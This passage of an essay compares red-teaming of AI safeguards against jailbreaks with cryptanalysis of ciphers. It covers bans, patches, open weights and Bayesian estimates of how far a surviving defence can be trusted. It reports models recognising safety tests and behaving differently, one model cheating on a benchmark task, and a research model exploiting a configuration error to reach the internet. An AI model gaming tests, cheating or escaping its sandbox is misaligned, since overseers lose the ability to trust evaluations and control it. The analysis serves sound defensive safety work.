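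Successful attacks tend to stay relevant for longer than failed ones. FAR.AI's testers broke DeepSeek's new model with a jailbreak that someone had posted for the previous one. A developer can keep a collection of old attacks and run them on each new version with little effort. But if nobody could break the old version, that is much weaker evidence about the new one, because new training may have introduced a flaw.

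A trial as long as the AES contest would last longer than most models stay in use, but shorter trials are possible. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI requires a safety review before it moves a model from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Outside parties test its most capable models and their protections against misuse. OpenAI also said it had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra and some other models to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

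Vassilev recommends that testers keep looking for new adversarial prompts after release and that developers keep updating the guardrails. He also recommends that both expect some attacks to succeed and plan how to limit the damage and recover quickly.

### Patches and bans

Someone who recorded pictures sent under a weak image cipher in 2009 can still decrypt them today, even if the sender switched to AES the following year. The sender can't get the recordings back and may never learn they exist. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, Schneier (2020) calls such attacks passive because the attacker can collect encrypted traffic and work on it later.

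Most jailbreaks require the attacker to send prompts to a live system, where the developer can log them, notice a pattern, close the account and retrain the filter. This weakens the case for finding every flaw before release, since the developer has a chance to fix some of them later.

Bans are less effective against an attacker who can open new accounts. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of getting the account banned, and finding a jailbreak takes 500 attempts. The chance of making all 500 from one account is $0.98^{500}$, or about 1 in 24,000. But an attacker who opens a new account after every ban would need only about ten extra accounts on average, and would keep what they learned from earlier attempts. Bans are much more effective if the developer checks identities or can recognise the same person's methods.

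A patch also can't undo an answer the model has already given. If a jailbreak helps someone write a fraudulent email, fixing the jailbreak the next day prevents most of the harm it would have caused, but if it gives someone the missing step in making a biological weapon, the fix comes too late. The case for attacking defences before release is therefore strongest for the most serious kinds of misuse, even when the developer monitors its service well.

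For models with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek's, the comparison with recorded pictures is quite close. An attacker can work offline for as long as they like, and every flaw in the safeguards stays permanently in the downloaded copies.

### Partial protection

Cryptographers reject ciphers over impractical attacks, as they did with Magenta. But Schneier notes that ciphers academics consider broken often remain usable in practice, because breaking into the computer that runs them is easier than attacking the ciphers.

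Safeguards can be useful in the same way. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model if doing so were free, 50 of them would spend $1,000 on it, and two would spend $10,000. A safeguard that costs just over $1,000 to break would stop at least 950 people. Vassilev's stated aim is likewise to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford.

Testers still need to attack safeguards before release, because the only way to estimate how much money, time and skill it takes to break one is to try. They should report those amounts, because the verdict "broken", though useful for a cipher, doesn't tell people enough about a safeguard. FAR.AI made an early attempt at this by pricing attacks on four deployed models.

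The effort required of the first attacker can also overstate how much protection a safeguard gives. If one of the 50 publishes a universal jailbreak, the other 950 can use it with little effort until the developer patches it. The safeguard's protection therefore depends partly on how quickly the developer can detect and patch a public jailbreak.

### Nothing to fall back on

Anyone who wanted to encrypt images could use AES, so they lost almost nothing by rejecting a new image cipher without testing it. An AI developer has no tested and trusted safeguard to use instead. It can delay the model, release it to fewer people or offer a less capable one, but each of these takes something away from legitimate users.

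The closest thing to a common standard of proof is a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power use similar arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" but says that making them as rigorous for AI will be difficult, because new abilities bring complexity that is hard to foresee.

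The lack of an alternative strengthens the case for attacking safeguards, since no earlier record of failed attacks can substitute for testing them. But it also supports Anthropic's argument, in the Fable 5 case, against withdrawing a model over a single narrow jailbreak.

### Models that recognise a test

A cipher gives the same output whether a tester or a spy is using it. A language model might detect signs of a test, such as an implausible company name or a file that is too tempting, and act differently. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

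In a study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) looked at agents on long tasks in which the agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use, which is the opposite of the worry that models behave better when they think someone is watching.

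Telling the models that the situation was a test made no significant difference. Telling them what the test measured changed the results substantially, in one direction if the description was correct and in the other if it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose incorrectly. For example, a model that thinks a test is about persistence might work around a restriction that it would otherwise respect.

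An informal experiment on a newer model suggests the opposite. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to one test that tempted the model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and in 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

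The two findings may be compatible. The added line says that the test measures behaviour, which gives the model a good idea of the test's purpose. Fable 5.2 may therefore have reacted much as Hsu and Arnesen's models did when told the correct objective. Either way, a test of behaviour can be wrong in both directions, and a correction that works for one model may not work for the next version.

A language model may behave differently when it suspects a test, but this is less of a problem for attacks on safeguards. If a jailbreak produces working instructions for a weapon, it doesn't matter whether the model suspected a test. Suspicion can only cast doubt on failed attacks, because a model might refuse a tester and then help a real attacker who sends a more natural request. A separate classifier will normally give the same text the same score whoever sends it. But most defences also include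 the model's own refusal training, so testers should make their requests look like those of real users.

Several organisations conclude that testing before release must be combined with other measures. METR, quoted in The Decoder, says that testing capabilities before release is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends keeping models' reasoning readable, giving outside evaluators meaningful access and strengthening safeguards after release. Apollo Research (2026) points out that the EU's Code of Practice already asks developers to minimise deception during tests, such as deliberate underperformance, and to leave a safety margin for uncertainty.

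### Whether the field will settle down

Schneier, who helped design one of the five AES finalists, thought in 2020 that machine-learning security resembled codebreaking in the 1990s. Attacks were easy to find, and researchers broke defences soon after publication. In cryptography, "the science settled down" as people came to understand how attack and defence interact. Schneier expected machine learning to settle down too within some years, and predicted that attacks on companies' deployed systems would not remain the norm.

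If this is right, today's broken defences are normal for a young field. There would also be reason to encourage attacks, because cryptographers learned to design good ciphers largely by breaking bad ones.

Schneier thought the comparison was imperfect. The 2020 essay calls machine learning "a sloppy misunderstood mess" with much weaker mathematics than cryptography. It was written before today's language models were in wide use, and so far deployed systems have not reached the settled state Schneier predicted. Davies' team had broken every leading model it tried, although each had become harder to break.

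In the 2026 essay, Schneier contrasts cryptography, where the mathematics strongly favours the defender, with computer security, where the advantage can shift overnight. The essay doesn't discuss jailbreaks, but AI safeguards have so far behaved more like computer security. They have no key to lengthen, and a single new technique can defeat several products at once. Cryptography may also be less settled than it seemed. Schneier wrote in June that AI wasn't advancing the field, but within two months AI models had produced new attacks on ciphers.

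The 2020 essay also warns that attackers will usually target the ordinary software around a model, because it is the weakest part. A recent incident at OpenAI fits this warning, although the attacker was a model. In September 2026, according to EconoTimes, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models for eleven days. Attacking only the safety classifier would not have found that error, so attacks before release should also cover the surrounding software.

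### The breaks that researchers publish

None of these comparisons shows how many defences are breakable. Published breaks are not a random sample, because researchers choose targets that look weak and rarely publish failed attacks.

Published results can overstate how many ciphers are breakable. Suppose half of 400 ciphers are breakable. Researchers attack the 150 that look weakest, of which 120 are breakable, and they break 100. They publish all 100 successes but only five of the 50 failures. About 95% of the published attacks therefore succeeded, although only half of the ciphers are breakable.

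Li and colleagues counted more than 400 papers proposing chaotic image ciphers up to 2011, and at most 150 analysing them. Even if every analysis had broken a different cipher, fewer than 38% of the designs would have been publicly broken. The true share of breakable designs could be that low if all the others were sound, or as high as 100% if nobody had tried to break the others.

Two kinds of evidence avoid this problem. One is a proof about a whole class of designs, such as the universal attack on linear image ciphers, which applies to every member, including those nobody selected for study. The other is a random sample. Researchers could draw 30 defences at random from all those published in a year, attack each with the same budget and report every result. If they broke 27, they could be fairly confident that this budget would break between 73% and 98% of that year's defences. The studies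 of twelve language-model defences and thirteen image-classifier defences did not use random samples.

For deployed AI systems, the bias can run in the opposite direction, because non-disclosure agreements may keep successful attacks private.

### How much survival is worth

The share of defences that are breakable affects how confident anyone should be in a defence that has survived an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of defences are breakable and an attack team breaks 80% of the breakable ones it examines.

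Out of 1,000 defences, 900 are breakable and 100 are sound. The team breaks 720, which leaves 280 survivors. Of these, 180 are breakable and 100 are sound, so a survivor is still breakable with probability

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 1} = \frac{0.18}{0.28} \approx 64\%.$$

The team exposed 720 bad defences before anyone relied on them, which raised the share of sound ones among those left from 10% to 36%. That share may still seem disappointing after a serious attack.

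Now replace the attack with a test that 95% of breakable defences and 99% of sound ones pass. A histogram test might behave like this, or a list of old jailbreaks. Of the 1,000 defences, 855 breakable and 99 sound ones pass:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.95}{0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.855}{0.954} \approx 90\%.$$

Passing the test lowers the probability that a defence is breakable only from 90% to 89.6%, so the designer learns almost nothing. About 39 such tests would provide as much evidence as one attack, but only if their results were independent. Results from tests of the same cipher-image, or from lists that share many jailbreaks, are far from independent.

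Since nobody knows the true share of breakable defences, it is worth trying other values.

| Share breakable at the start | Share still breakable after surviving the attack | Share still breakable after passing the weak test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 49% |
| 90% | 64% | 90% |
| 99% | 95% | 99% |

In every row, the attack provides useful evidence and the weak test does not, so the comparison between them doesn't depend on the biased record of published breaks. How much to trust a defence that survives does depend on that record, and in the bottom row there is little reason for confidence even in a defence that has survived a serious attack.

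More attackers would help if they used different methods. Suppose a second team independently has the same 80% chance of breaking a breakable defence. If the defence survives both teams, the probability that it is breakable falls from 64% to 26%. A second team that uses much the same methods as the first will miss many of the same flaws. If it can break only 30% of the breakable defences that the first team missed, the probability falls only to 56%. This is a good reason to combine human testers, automated attacks and government experts, each of which has found flaws that others missed.

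The 80% is also hard to know. A developer could estimate it by mixing defences with known flaws in with the real ones and counting how many of the flawed ones the team breaks. Known flaws may be easier to find than unknown ones, so the estimate would probably be too high.

The calculation also treats every defence as either breakable or sound. If Vassilev is right that every set of guardrails has some prompt that defeats it, all AI defences are breakable, and no test could lower the probability that a given defence is breakable below 100%. It makes more sense to ask whether someone can break the defence for less than, say, $10,000. The same arithmetic then applies, with "sound" meaning that an attack would cost at least that much.

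Finally, the result of an attack becomes less reliable with every update to the system. Suppose a developer changes its system once a month, and each change has a 5% chance of making a sound defence breakable. A defence that survived the first attack starts with a 64% chance of being breakable. If nobody attacks it again, that chance rises to 81% after a year.
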